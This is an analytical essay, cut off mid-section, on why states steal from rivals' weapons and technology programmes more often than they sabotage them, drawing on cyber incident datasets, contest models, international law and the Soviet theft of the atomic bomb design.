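# Why States Steal from Rivals' Strategic Technology Programmes More Often Than They Sabotage Them

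## What counts as espionage and sabotage, and how often states do each

A state can act secretly against a rival's weapons or technology through espionage, which obtains information the rival wants to protect, or sabotage, which makes the rival's own work go worse. States have long used both against strategic technology programmes, which are efforts, backed by a state or important to one, to build a technology that could shift the balance of power. Soviet agents copied the design of the American atomic bomb in the 1940s, and the Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges in the 2000s. A common view holds that states steal from such programmes far more often than they damage them. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what counts as theft and what counts as damage.

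Espionage and sabotage conflict once a state has gained access to a rival's programme. Suppose an intelligence service has recruited an engineer at a rival's missile laboratory or broken into the laboratory's network. It can keep copying drawings and test results until someone notices. It can also use the same engineer or network to corrupt a guidance file or ruin a test stand, but then the laboratory's staff will look for a cause, the service will probably lose its access, and the engineer will probably go to prison. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025), an article on sabotage as a tool of statecraft, describes spies as averse by temperament to disrupting the organisations they have entered, because disruption may expose them.

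### The terms

Espionage includes spying on a rival's technology without intending to copy it. For example, an intelligence service might read a missile laboratory's email only to learn when the missile will be ready. In this report, "theft" means only espionage that aims to copy technology. The distinction matters later because statistics on espionage usually combine theft with other spying.

Sabotage is harder to define. Rovner and colleagues compared writing on it from military history, intelligence studies, industrial relations, public administration and cybersecurity, and defined it as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction, a term that students of war take from Clausewitz, means the ordinary trouble of any large organisation. Rovner (2022), in *Sabotage and War in Cyberspace*, gives broken machines, sick soldiers, paperwork errors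 and flat tyres as examples. A saboteur adds to these everyday problems until managers can no longer cope. This can be done with explosives or through office work. During the Second World War the American Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, advised sympathisers behind enemy lines to misfile important documents and to refer every question to a committee of at least five people.

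Under this definition, a saboteur gets inside the target unnoticed and works through its people, machines, software or supplies. Unlike a spy, he produces an effect that the victim can see, even if the victim mistakes its cause. Israel's attack on Hezbollah in September 2024 had all these features. Thousands of pagers that the group had bought for its own use exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Rovner and colleagues put less weight on the explosions than on the effect on communications afterwards, when Hezbollah's operatives no longer trusted their equipment. Engineers who suspect a colleague or a supplier may likewise lose more time to the suspicion than to the original fault.

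Covert action differs from espionage and sabotage in being defined by whether a state acknowledges its role. American law defines it as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or publicly acknowledged. Propaganda, secret payments to a party and arson can all qualify. Sabotage often qualifies too, but a saboteur may want the credit. In February 2025, Benjamin Netanyahu gave Donald Trump a golden pager, a reference to Israel's exploding-pager attack on Hezbollah. Intelligence scholars also distinguish covert from clandestine operations. In a clandestine operation the victim notices nothing amiss, whereas in a covert one the victim may see the damage but be unable to tell who caused it. Sabotage typically starts as clandestine and becomes covert once the victim notices the damage.

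Subversion also works from within, but it aims to make the target do something. Rovner and colleagues call it generative because it brings about a particular opinion, decision or policy, whereas sabotage only takes away capability. In an election, for example, they count interference that steers the result as subversion and interference that spoils the voting process as sabotage. By the same distinction, secretly persuading a minister to cancel a weapons programme would be subversion, and setting its scientists against one another until the work slows down would be sabotage.

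Overt attack is open military force against a programme, such as bombing. It can succeed even when the defender knows exactly what is happening, because the attacker can overwhelm him. Lawyers draw a similar line, with less confidence. Ken Watkin, once the Canadian forces' Judge Advocate General, points out in Articles of War's *Intelligence Wars* (2026) that no treaty defines sabotage. Red Cross commentaries and military manuals stress destruction behind enemy lines, while dictionaries and several national criminal codes include mere obstruction. Watkin prefers the broad reading but would not ordinarily apply the word to open conventional attacks. He still considers sabotage an integral part of campaigns such as Israel's Operation Rising Lion against Iran, which also involved open force. The parts of such a campaign have to be classified separately, with agents' actions inside the country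 counted as sabotage and bombing by aircraft as overt attack.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose a state learns that its rival buys vacuum pumps through a trading company in a neutral country, and bribes someone at the company to fit bearings that fail after weeks instead of years. No agent enters the rival's plant, but the pumps break down from the inside, and the plant's staff see them break. This is plainly sabotage under the definition by Rovner and colleagues, even if the staff blame the manufacturer or repair every pump. An export control banning the sale of pumps would have the same aim of denial, which means keeping a rival from having a capability, but it would not be sabotage because the state would be acting openly and from outside.

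Some definitions are narrower. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026), the manual for a large public dataset, describes sabotage as the "intentional, irreparable destruction of information, networks, or devices". Pump damage that a mechanic can repair in an afternoon would not count, and the database would exclude it anyway because nobody broke into a network.

Suppose intruders put malware on the control computers of a rocket-fuel plant and spend a year copying valve settings and temperature logs without changing anything. This is espionage, because the plant makes as much fuel as before. But a saboteur would also want to know the valve settings before acting, and the intruders might be able to use the same access to change them later. If the plant's owners find the malware, they cannot tell from the copied files whether the intruders meant to build a similar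 plant or wreck this one.

The sensible rule is to classify by what the operators have done so far, and to call the malware espionage until they degrade something. The drawback is that an unknown share of what is recorded as espionage is preparation for sabotage that has not happened yet or never will. Conversely, Rovner and colleagues observe that sabotage often takes long preparation, during which agents have ample opportunity to steal, so an operation remembered for its damage may also have been a theft.

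### What the incident counts show

The closest things to a full count of secret operations are databases of cyber operations, which researchers compile from public reports. One of the most useful for this question is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which covers operations by one rival state against another. Its compilers describe version 2.0 in *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, published in October 2022 by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point. It holds 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61 per cent of them, simple disruption 28 per cent, and the more serious type that the compilers call degradation 10.7 per cent.

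The coding rules affect how reliable those figures are. The compilers leave out criminals and other non-state actors, although they mark incidents that a third party initiated. They count an operation as one incident even if it included many attacks. For each incident, they collect a news summary and a technical report, and the team leaders then check the entry. They also concede an unavoidable bias, because people from American state agencies contributed to the project.

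The size of espionage's lead depends on whether disruptions, which make up 28 per cent of the total, count as sabotage. Espionage is nearly six times as common as degradation alone, but only about 1.6 times as common as degradation and disruption combined. Much depends on how one classifies cases like denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker floods a network with traffic until it stops responding. In 2022 Rovner called these low-impact sabotage, but the definition he and his co-authors published three years later requires degradation "from within", and a flood from outside does not obviously meet it. On a strict reading, then, a good part of the disruption in such datasets may not be sabotage.

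The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, keeps the *Cyber Operations Tracker*, which covers publicly known operations by suspected state sponsors since 2005, whether or not they target rivals. The Council's staff start from existing lists and add press reports, government statements and the publications of security companies. They count as sabotage only malware that disrupts a physical process, such as a power supply, and they file the destruction of data separately. The tracker's main page gives no overall percentages, but it records seventy-six operations for 2019, most of them espionage.

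Segal and Grigsby's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*, an early update, gives a full breakdown for 2017. Of the twenty-eight operations revealed that year, twenty (71 per cent) were espionage, three sabotage, two data destruction, two denial of service and one website defacement. Sabotage and data destruction together made up 18 per cent. With numbers this small, reclassifying three or four incidents would change the shares noticeably, and the figures are nearly a decade old. Later figures would not be strictly comparable, because staff added a category for financial theft in early 2020, after North Korean raids on banks and cryptocurrency exchanges (Council on Foreign Relations, *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*). An update by Segal and Fendorf, under the same title, extends the record to June 2024 but does not give shares by type.

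A much larger University of Maryland database shows the same pattern. It records 13,327 cyber events between 2014 and 2023, and attacks meant to steal information were the most common. Disruptive attacks jumped in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and fell back to their earlier level in 2023. But the database also covers attacks by non-state actors, including criminals, who steal data too, so it is weaker evidence about governments than its size might suggest.

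The war itself is a harder test, because a state already fighting openly has less reason to avoid causing damage. Rovner had expected Russia to begin with a burst of cyber operations against Ukrainian communications. Five months into the invasion, relying largely on two Microsoft reports, he found that most Russian activity in cyberspace was espionage and propaganda, with only "a smattering of sabotage". This was an early reading of one war, based partly on information from a company that was helping Ukraine defend itself, but it went against what he and many others had predicted.

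### What the counts miss

All of these databases include only operations that somebody has noticed and made public. When the Council launched its tracker, Segal wrote in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations* that it was hard to tell whether states were mounting more attacks or companies and governments were just finding more of them. The Council also warns that its staff over-report incidents in countries where English is widely spoken, and that intelligence agencies may not disclose what they know.

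Theft and sabotage can both go unnoticed, but for different reasons. A spy who copies information leaves the owner with everything he had before, so the owner may learn of the theft years later or never. Sabotage breaks machines, but the owner may not suspect it because machines also break on their own. In a 2023 American University interview, *Constructing a 'Theory of Sabotage'*, Rovner describes a trade-off between secrecy and effect, in which the more an operation achieves, the more likely someone is to discover it. If he is right, the public record will contain too many spectacular cases and too few of the small, patient ones, which he considers the most typical.

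People also see sabotage where there was none. After a train derailment killed 151 people in India in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan, but forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track, and investigators never filed a charge sheet. The true number of sabotage operations is therefore not necessarily higher than the recorded number, though for subtle industrial faults it probably is.

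A larger gap in the data comes from counting only cyber operations. Networks suit spying because a single intrusion can yield an enormous number of files. Rovner and colleagues argue that older methods still work better for physical damage, and they note that recent sabotage against NATO members in Europe has overwhelmingly used traditional means. In 2025 Poland closed a Russian consulate after it found evidence that Russian intelligence services were behind a fire that destroyed a shopping centre. A database of network intrusions would not include such fires. It would also omit traditional theft, such as documents photographed by agents, but it still seems likely to show a higher share of espionage than a complete dataset would.

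The incidents that Segal and Grigsby added at the end of 2017 include operations against Ethiopian dissidents, international sports federations, a Taiwanese bank and email accounts at the British Parliament. Few of these have anything to do with copying a weapon. The 61 per cent in the rivals' dataset also covers espionage of every kind, and the published summary does not show how much of it was theft of technology.

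Even a complete count would not show whether states prefer espionage to sabotage, because many intruders can read files and do nothing else. An intelligence service that steals because it cannot sabotage has not chosen between the two. Testing for a preference would require cases in which a state could have done either.

The claim that states steal more often than they sabotage holds up fairly well for publicly known cyber operations between rival states. Going by the 2000 to 2020 percentages, more than four in five acts of degradation would have to be missing from the record for their true number to equal that of recorded espionage operations. That share would be higher still if some espionage also went unnoticed. If disruption counts as sabotage too, only a little over a third of sabotage would have to be missing, which is not hard to imagine. The published figures do not give a separate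 share for strategic technology programmes. For those, the claim is a plausible hypothesis, and the evidence for or against it has to come from the histories of particular programmes.

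## Why stealing usually serves a state better than breaking

A state that could either copy a rival's programme or damage it has at least five reasons to prefer copying. The benefit may last longer, and other rivals do not share it. Copying also keeps the state's access open, provokes the victim less, and is a less demanding secret operation. These reasons differ a good deal in strength, and each fails in some circumstances, which is where one should expect to find sabotage in the history of weapons programmes.

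### Copies outlast damage

A state can keep using a design it has stolen, but a rival can usually repair a sabotaged machine and put it back into service. Rovner and colleagues point out that states building nuclear weapons can replace faulty parts and find new suppliers, and that their engineers keep learning while they do so.

This argument assumes that the thief can turn stolen information into a working product, which takes materials, plant and skilled people. A state that lacks them may be left with only a set of drawings. The argument also assumes that the victim has unused capacity, stocks and working hours that can make up for losses. German arms manufacturers found a good deal of such slack under Allied bombing.

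Whether a sabotaged programme can make up lost time matters more here than whether it can repair the damage. Suppose a saboteur wrecks the only test stand at a missile laboratory, and the laboratory needs nine months to rebuild it. Unless the engineers can then work faster than planned, the missile enters service nine months late, and perhaps its successor does too. A theft that saves the thief's own engineers nine months also shifts a schedule once, by the same amount. If only the gap between the two states matters, the two operations are worth about the same. Theft is worth more only if the victim can catch up, or if the thief can keep using the stolen design in later work.

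Stolen designs also go out of date. When a new generation of a technology arrives every year or two, a copy may be obsolete by the time the thief has built it, and delaying the leader may be worth more. Similarly, a state that expects a war next spring has little use for a design that its factories would need three years to put into production, but it would benefit greatly from a delay to the enemy's missile. The lasting value of a stolen design is therefore a good reason to steal in long rivalries over slow-moving technologies, but a much weaker one elsewhere.

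### Sabotage helps every other rival

If one state secretly damages another's programme, every other competitor gains on the target too, without sharing the effort or risk. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied this problem among lobbyists, who can either improve their own case or damage a particular competitor's. He concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, found in contests with few competitors, because the other competitors get part of the benefit.

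A simple model shows how quickly this effect sets in. Economists often assume that a competitor's chance of winning equals its own effort divided by everyone's effort. In an example from Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, two political parties compete for office, and each party's chance is its share of all the advertising. For a race between N states to build a new weapon, the same formula is

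p₁ = e₁ / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)

where p₁ is the first state's chance of winning and e₁ is its effort, counting everything that moves its programme forward. Suppose that all the states start with an effort of 1. A successful theft raises the thief's effort by 20 per cent, to 1.2, and a successful act of sabotage cuts one rival's effort by 20 per cent, to 0.8.

| Equal states in the race | Chance before | After theft | After sabotage of one rival |
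|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 37.5% | 35.7% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 20.8% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% |

In a two-state race, sabotage works slightly better than theft. Only the ratio between the two efforts matters, and cutting the rival's effort by 20 per cent changes that ratio as much as raising one's own by 25 per cent. Adding a third state reverses the result. With five states, sabotage lowers the victim's chance of winning by 3.3 percentage points, but the saboteur gains only a quarter of that and the other three states gain the rest. To do as well as a thief who raises its own effort by 20 per cent, a saboteur in the five-state race would have to cut the victim's effort by two-thirds.

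Theft's advantage in the model depends heavily on the states being equal. If one leader has an effort of 6 and four followers have an effort of 1 each, each follower's chance is 10 per cent. A follower that gains 20 per cent from theft raises its chance to 11.8 per cent. Cutting the leader's effort by 20 per cent helps nearly as much, raising the follower's chance to 11.4 per cent, because the leader accounts for most of the effort the follower competes against. Sabotage can also do better than theft if it hits several rivals at once. If all four rivals in the equal five-state race buy a component from the same firm, and a faulty batch sets each of them back 20 per cent, the saboteur's chance rises to 23.8 per cent, which is higher than theft would give it.

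A more basic weakness is that the model leaves out the money and risk each option requires. A 20 per cent gain from theft may not require the same money and risk as a 20 per cent cut to a rival. It is also hard to decide how many competitors to count. Allies should not count as rivals, since the United States would not have minded if Britain had benefited from a delay to a Soviet weapon. In a rivalry between two blocs there may be only two competitors, and then the benefit to bystanders gives neither of them a reason to avoid sabotage.

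### Sabotage gives the spy away

A spy who starts breaking things will probably lose his access. As a rough illustration, suppose that while an engineer only copies drawings for a foreign service, his employer's security staff have a 5 per cent chance of discovering him in any given month. He will last twenty months on average. If he starts spoiling equipment and the monthly risk rises to 50 per cent, he will last an average of two. The service should order the sabotage only if the damage is worth more to it than eighteen months of drawings.

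Computer intrusions are fragile in the same way. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, an essay on nuclear risk, Acton explains that attackers generally have to tailor sophisticated malware to each target. Once they reveal it, the victim can clean the network and close the gap they came through, after which the malware no longer works. Sabotage may also disrupt other operations. Rovner and colleagues observe that counterintelligence officers who discover it may become so vigilant and ruthless that other agents have to stop collecting intelligence altogether.

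All this depends on sabotage being noticed by the victim, who may take it for an ordinary malfunction. Sabotage can even help a spy. Rovner and colleagues suggest that it may show a service how an organisation behaves under stress and make staff who are fed up with constant breakdowns easier to recruit.

The argument is also weak when the access yields little intelligence. A bribed supplier of vacuum pumps may know nothing worth stealing, so a service gives up little by using him for sabotage. It also gives up little by using an engineer who is about to retire, or a network that the laboratory plans to replace next month. But when a service has only one good way into a programme and expects to keep it, the fear of losing it is probably the most dependable of the five reasons to steal.

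### Law and custom are easier on spies

Lawyers have traditionally held that international law does not regulate peacetime espionage. The most detailed work on how that law applies to computer operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. In *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Jensen (2018), who was one of the experts, describes the manual as a record of their opinions and stresses that it is not itself law. Every rule needed the agreement of the whole group, and more than fifty states, including all the permanent members of the Security Council, commented on drafts.

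CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* records the experts' conclusion that "peacetime cyber espionage by States does not per se violate international law", although the method might. Espionage is usually a crime in the state being spied on, but that exposes the spy to prison without making his government legally liable.

Sabotage is more likely than theft to break international law. The manual's Rule 4 prohibits states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The experts give the example of an agent who uses a USB stick to put malware into equipment on foreign soil. If the damage is serious enough, sabotage may also break the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force. The experts' test is whether the operation's scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as force.

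This difference affects how the victim may respond. A state may answer an unfriendly but lawful act only with steps that are themselves lawful, such as expelling diplomats, which lawyers call retorsion. It may also answer an unlawful act with countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal. A minority of the Tallinn experts thought that the victim must try retorsion first if it is likely to work. A government that reads the law as most of the experts did can therefore justify a harsher reply to sabotage than to copying done from abroad.

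Dissenting views narrow this gap from both sides. Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, argued that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on force, and not itself a rule that a state can break. If he is right, minor sabotage that amounts neither to force nor to unlawful intervention may be as lawful as spying. Most of the Tallinn experts, however, held that cyber espionage does violate sovereignty if the spy is physically in the other country. On that view, an officer breaks international law by copying a laboratory's files on the premises, but not by copying them from his own country. Jensen doubts that states agree, since they have not treated espionage in itself as a violation of sovereignty even when it happens on their own territory. According to CCDCOE, most of the experts also thought that spying does not excuse an operation that would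 otherwise be illegal, though a minority thought that it sometimes does.

Law alone is unlikely to restrain a government that is willing to sabotage a foreign laboratory, and custom probably matters more. In 2015, after intruders whom American officials linked to China had copied the personnel records of millions of federal employees, some members of Congress wanted reprisals. But James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that the United States would not have hesitated to copy such records itself. It is hard to imagine him saying something similar about an explosion at a research centre.

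By custom, states tolerate the theft of technology less than other spying. Acton cites a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither country would steal intellectual property through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. In 2018 American counterintelligence officials judged that Chinese activity had fallen since the agreement and was aimed mostly at defence contractors and at computing and communications firms. The agreement did not stop either government from stealing weapons designs for its armed forces. It is less clear how it applied to technologies that matter to both companies and armies.

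A bigger problem for this explanation is that the victim may mistake spying for something worse. Acton writes about nuclear forces and the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to those forces. Uncertainty about an intruder's intentions is especially dangerous there, because leaders in a crisis may have to act before analysts have worked out what the malware does. Leaders may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered a break-in to military networks and assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

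These dangers are much smaller when the spy is in a research laboratory. A government that finds an intruder among its engine drawings has lost secrets, but has no reason to think its missiles are about to fail. Stealing technology should therefore carry less risk of escalation than spying on forces that are ready for use.

It is also uncertain how much retaliation sabotage provokes. Lennart Maschmeyer, one of Rovner's co-authors, writes in *A new and better quiet option?* that cyber conflict has so far produced no escalation. Rovner and colleagues suggest that a government may avoid naming the saboteur because a public accusation would pressure its leaders to act, or because it wants time to rebuild its defences. But the lack of escalation does not show that sabotage is safe, because states may have avoided the operations that would have provoked a strong response.

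### Secret damage is slow, small or hard to control

The trade-off between secrecy and effect, which Rovner described, already limits what sabotage can achieve. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), adds a further set of trade-offs for operations that secretly exploit weaknesses in a rival's own systems. They involve three quantities:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
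- Intensity is the severity of the effect on each target combined with the number of targets.
- Control is how far the attacker commands the system he has entered and the effects he produces through it.

Maschmeyer argues that a gain in speed, damage or control tends to bring losses in the other two, because secrecy and indirect methods take work to set up and maintain. Suppose a government wants to put a rival's rocket-engine plant out of action for a year. Its agents have to learn which machines the plant cannot run without, reach them unnoticed, and make sure the damage stays there. If a minister demands results in three weeks, the agents must skip most of this preparation. The machines may then suffer only minor faults, or the malware may spread to computers the agents did not mean to affect. If the agents take two years, they may do more damage with better control, but by then the plant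 may have changed its equipment or found them. Testing cannot remove much of the uncertainty, because the attackers do not have the target's network to practise on.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine from 2013, which had included five major disruptive cyber operations by the time he wrote. He chose it because Russia, a leading cyber power, faced a much weaker opponent, so the constraints should have been hard to see. He found that they still limited Russia's operations.

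This theory does not by itself explain a preference for theft, because Maschmeyer expressly confined his study to operations with active effects, such as disruption and damage, and left out the collection of information. Theft also requires slow reconnaissance, so it has no obvious advantage in speed, but it needs much less intensity and control. Half of a set of drawings still gives a spy's engineers something they can use, whereas half the intended damage from sabotage may take only an afternoon to repair. The spy also does not have to predict how a machine will behave when it fails.

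Healey (2022) objected in Lawfare that Maschmeyer's low estimate of cyber operations leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that such operations can be useful in many situations but become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A writer in War on the Rocks accepts that American cyber operations are slow but blames their organisation, arguing that US Cyber Command inherited the National Security Agency's patient habits and that its staff spend weeks or months on work that could help in a crisis within hours. If this is right, the trilemma is partly a result of how the command is managed, and reorganisation could ease it to some extent.

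A stronger objection is that strategic technology programmes often run for a decade, so a saboteur can work slowly and use the time to increase intensity and control. Maschmeyer answers in *A new and better quiet option?* that long campaigns to wear down a rival demand resources that only the largest states have, and usually bring marginal results. The Soviet KGB spent years training "illegals", spies who lived abroad under invented identities. They drew up plans to sabotage Western infrastructure and even tried to cause crop failures. Maschmeyer regards the programme as largely a series of failures and abandoned plans. His warning is fair for campaigns against whole economies, but a single weapons programme is a much smaller target.

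### When sabotage becomes the better choice

A state can learn from theft only what it doesn't already know, so a state that is far ahead of its rival has little to steal. Suppose a leader puts in three times the effort of its only rival and has a 75 per cent chance of winning. If stolen knowledge raises the leader's effort by 2 per cent, its chance rises to 75.4 per cent. If sabotage cuts the rival's effort by 20 per cent, the leader's chance rises to 78.9 per cent. Sabotage is clearly the better operation here, but the leader may choose neither, because it was already likely to win and has more to lose if the rival responds in kind.

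A state may also want to stop a rival's programme even when doing so wins it no race. The contest model assumes a single winner, but this fits nuclear weapons badly because a second state can build them after the first. A country that already has the bomb gains nothing by copying a beginner's design, but it may badly want to keep the beginner from finishing. It also has no reason to mind that sabotage benefits other states, because it is not racing them. Each threatened state would still prefer that another took the risk, so the saboteur is likely to be the one that feels most endangered.

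According to Rovner and colleagues, nuclear programmes in particular attract sabotage because a new programme needs specialised components, many from abroad, and needs scientists and officials to work together for many years. Most countries that started one never built a weapon, so even minor sabotage may do serious damage. But Rovner and colleagues doubt that sabotage can stop a committed government without help from sanctions, diplomacy or military force.

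The third condition is a bottleneck, meaning a plant, part or material that production cannot continue without and that cannot soon be replaced. In the 1970s Israel reportedly planted explosives on a reactor core in a French port that was bound for Iraq, which could not easily buy another. A bottleneck also eases the trade-off between secrecy and effect, because a small team can do a lot of damage by attacking it. In the five-state race, sabotage has to remove two-thirds of a rival's effort to match a modest theft, and a saboteur seems unlikely to manage that without a bottleneck to attack.

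However, defenders can also look for bottlenecks and guard them, build a second plant or keep spares. An outside state may also misjudge which parts are irreplaceable unless it has spied on the programme first.

War makes sabotage more attractive in some ways, because retaliation matters less and a delay of a few months may decide a campaign. But guards are also more alert in wartime, and Rovner and colleagues think sabotage is generally more likely to succeed in peacetime.

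### What the cases should show

If these explanations are right, the history of particular programmes should bear out the following predictions:

- States that are behind should mostly steal, and states that are ahead should be readier to sabotage. The best evidence would be a state that changed its behaviour as its position changed.
- Sabotage should be more common when there are only two serious competitors, when one leader dominates the race, or when a single supplier serves several rivals.
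- Industries with plenty of slack should make up the time they lose to sabotage or bombing. Lasting delays should come from damage to bottlenecks.
- Thieves should gain least where they lack the skills and plant to use what they take, or where the technology moves on before they can copy it.
- Services with a valuable source should refuse to risk it on sabotage. When they do sabotage, they should use access that was of little use for spying or was about to end.
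- States should be more willing to sabotage when the victim cannot easily retaliate or when the two are already at war.
- Sabotage that does serious damage should take long preparation. Governments in a hurry should tend to bomb the target or try something else.

These circumstances often occur together, so several explanations may fit the same theft equally well. A state that is behind has more to steal, but it may also lack the skill to sabotage a more advanced rival and have good reason to fear retaliation. Cases in which a capable state had access to a programme and considered damaging it are much more informative, especially if records of its officials' reasoning survive.

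## Soviet theft of the atomic bomb design, 1941–1949

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a near copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had exploded in New Mexico four years earlier. Soviet spies had taken the design from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, in which British scientists also took part. Some of the spies spent years in the project's laboratories, and no evidence has emerged that any of them damaged the work. The United States and Britain prepared in 1948 to sabotage the Soviet programme but never did so.

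### What the spies passed on

In the summer of 1941 the MAUD report, written by a committee of British physicists, estimated that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work would take two or three years. Enriched uranium contains an unusually large share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The report reached Moscow that October. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway names the source as John Cairncross, one of the "Cambridge Five" who spied for Moscow from inside the British establishment.

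OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an American government history, contains most of what is known about the later spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and refugee in Britain, volunteered to spy for Soviet intelligence in late 1941. He later joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and passed on detailed information about the design. He returned to Britain in 1946 to work on the British bomb, continued to spy intermittently, and confessed in January 1950. Theodore Hall, a physicist who volunteered as a teenager, supplied less detail than Fuchs but confirmed much of his material. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, passed what he learned to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. None of the three knew the other two were spying.

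Other sources reported on the plants. In 1943, one codenamed QUANTUM described gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. That October, a physicist codenamed MAR moved to Hanford, where the Americans were building reactors to make plutonium. Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo reported on a reactor project in Canada. Historians estimate that the Soviets obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material in total.

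### How Soviet managers used the material

The Soviet government did nothing with the MAUD report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British were feeding him false information. Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb only in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who became its scientific director, read the report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

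*Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) credits such secret reports with turning the Kremlin's attention to nuclear science. That fairly describes how the project began, but the reports brought it few resources. Kurchatov's laboratory had about 100 people in 1944, including support staff. That September he told Beria that he had spent a month on 3,000 pages of new intelligence and that the state of the Soviet work remained "completely unsatisfactory". Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), reporting on Holloway's research, says Soviet leaders felt no urgency even just before the first American test. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

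Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that he was reading stolen documents, so he proposed promising lines of research as if they were his own ideas, and the physicists then did the work independently. The intelligence saved less time as a result, but he could check it against their findings. He also had physicists check other foreign information. After a Soviet interview with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in late 1945, Kurchatov (1945) picked out a remark about how effectively a bomb would use its uranium and asked for three leading theorists to analyse it.

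According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov's strategy after Hiroshima was to follow the Manhattan Project's route, working on both plutonium and uranium-235. For the first test he chose the American plutonium design. In this implosion design, conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. The simpler method of firing one piece of enriched uranium into another does not work with plutonium. Soviet managers had the implosion design from two spies who did not know about each other, which made a deception by the FBI much less likely. The managers also had reason to fear for their lives if the test failed.

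### Which information saved the most time

Knowing that a bomb was possible could have saved the Soviet Union years if Stalin had acted on it in 1941. He kept the project small until August 1945, so the knowledge gave Kurchatov little more than a laboratory and a trained staff. It became public that month, when newspapers reported the bombing of Hiroshima.

Information about methods was more valuable. In 1940 Kurchatov had seen two ways to sustain a chain reaction. One combined natural uranium with heavy water, a scarce form of water that slows neutrons. The other used enriched uranium with ordinary water or perhaps carbon. The Americans showed that natural uranium would work with very pure graphite, a form of carbon, so a reactor needed neither heavy water nor enriched fuel. Soviet physicists were already studying carbon and might have reached this result alone. Even if they had not, they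 would have read about it in August 1945, when the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how it made the bomb. The spies therefore gave Kurchatov information on methods only a few years early, at a time when he had almost no uranium to use it on.

The Smyth Report left out implosion, so once the Soviet programme had money and people, the bomb design was the most important thing that only spies could supply. It probably also saved the most time. Soviet physicists did not test a bomb of their own design until September 1951. Building the American bomb may have delayed their own by keeping them busy, or sped it up through what they learned.

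It is harder to judge how much the drawings and figures from the plants helped. They must have spared Soviet engineers some false starts, but the engineers still had to build reactors and separation plants in a country that had lost some 26 million people and much of its industry.

Estimates of the total time saved range from nothing to about three years. OSTI gives at least twelve to eighteen months. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, put it at about a year and add that the intelligence would have been useless without Soviet calculations. They work at the institute that Kurchatov founded and were writing for an anniversary, so they had some reason to favour the scientists over the spies. Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies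 a saving of roughly two to three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that there was any saving, because Soviet scientists had to check and adapt everything the spies sent, though he accepts that the material removed a great deal of uncertainty. Checking did take time, but checking a working design normally takes less time than inventing one.

A stronger objection is that uranium, not knowledge, set the pace. In the spring of 1944 Kurchatov reported that his laboratory had finished its theoretical work and could not go further without uranium. He wanted 100 tons, but that year's plan required only half a ton of the metal from industry. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 Soviet leaders still did not know where their uranium would come from. By then a Soviet team had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt.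 Kurchatov reportedly thought this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor, the same saving that Kovalchuk and colleagues attribute to all Soviet espionage. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people. About half of them were mining or looking for uranium, and another third worked in construction.

The two explanations can be combined. A country can test a plutonium bomb only once it has both a working design and enough plutonium, so the date depends on whichever comes later. If the Soviet Union would have had its own design at the end of 1950, and had enough plutonium by the middle of 1949, the stolen design saved eighteen months. If the plutonium had come a year later, it would have saved only six months. A saving of one to two years is therefore plausible. Holloway's upper figure would probably require that stolen information also sped up the reactors, and the evidence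 for that is thinner.

### Why no sabotage came to light

The wartime alliance is the most obvious reason Soviet agents did not sabotage the Manhattan Project. Until May 1945 the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany, and the bomb might have been used against it. An agent caught wrecking equipment could have endangered the alliance. But this does not explain the absence of sabotage after the war, when relations were worsening and several spies were still in place. Greenglass remained in the army until March 1946, and Fuchs left Los Alamos the same year.

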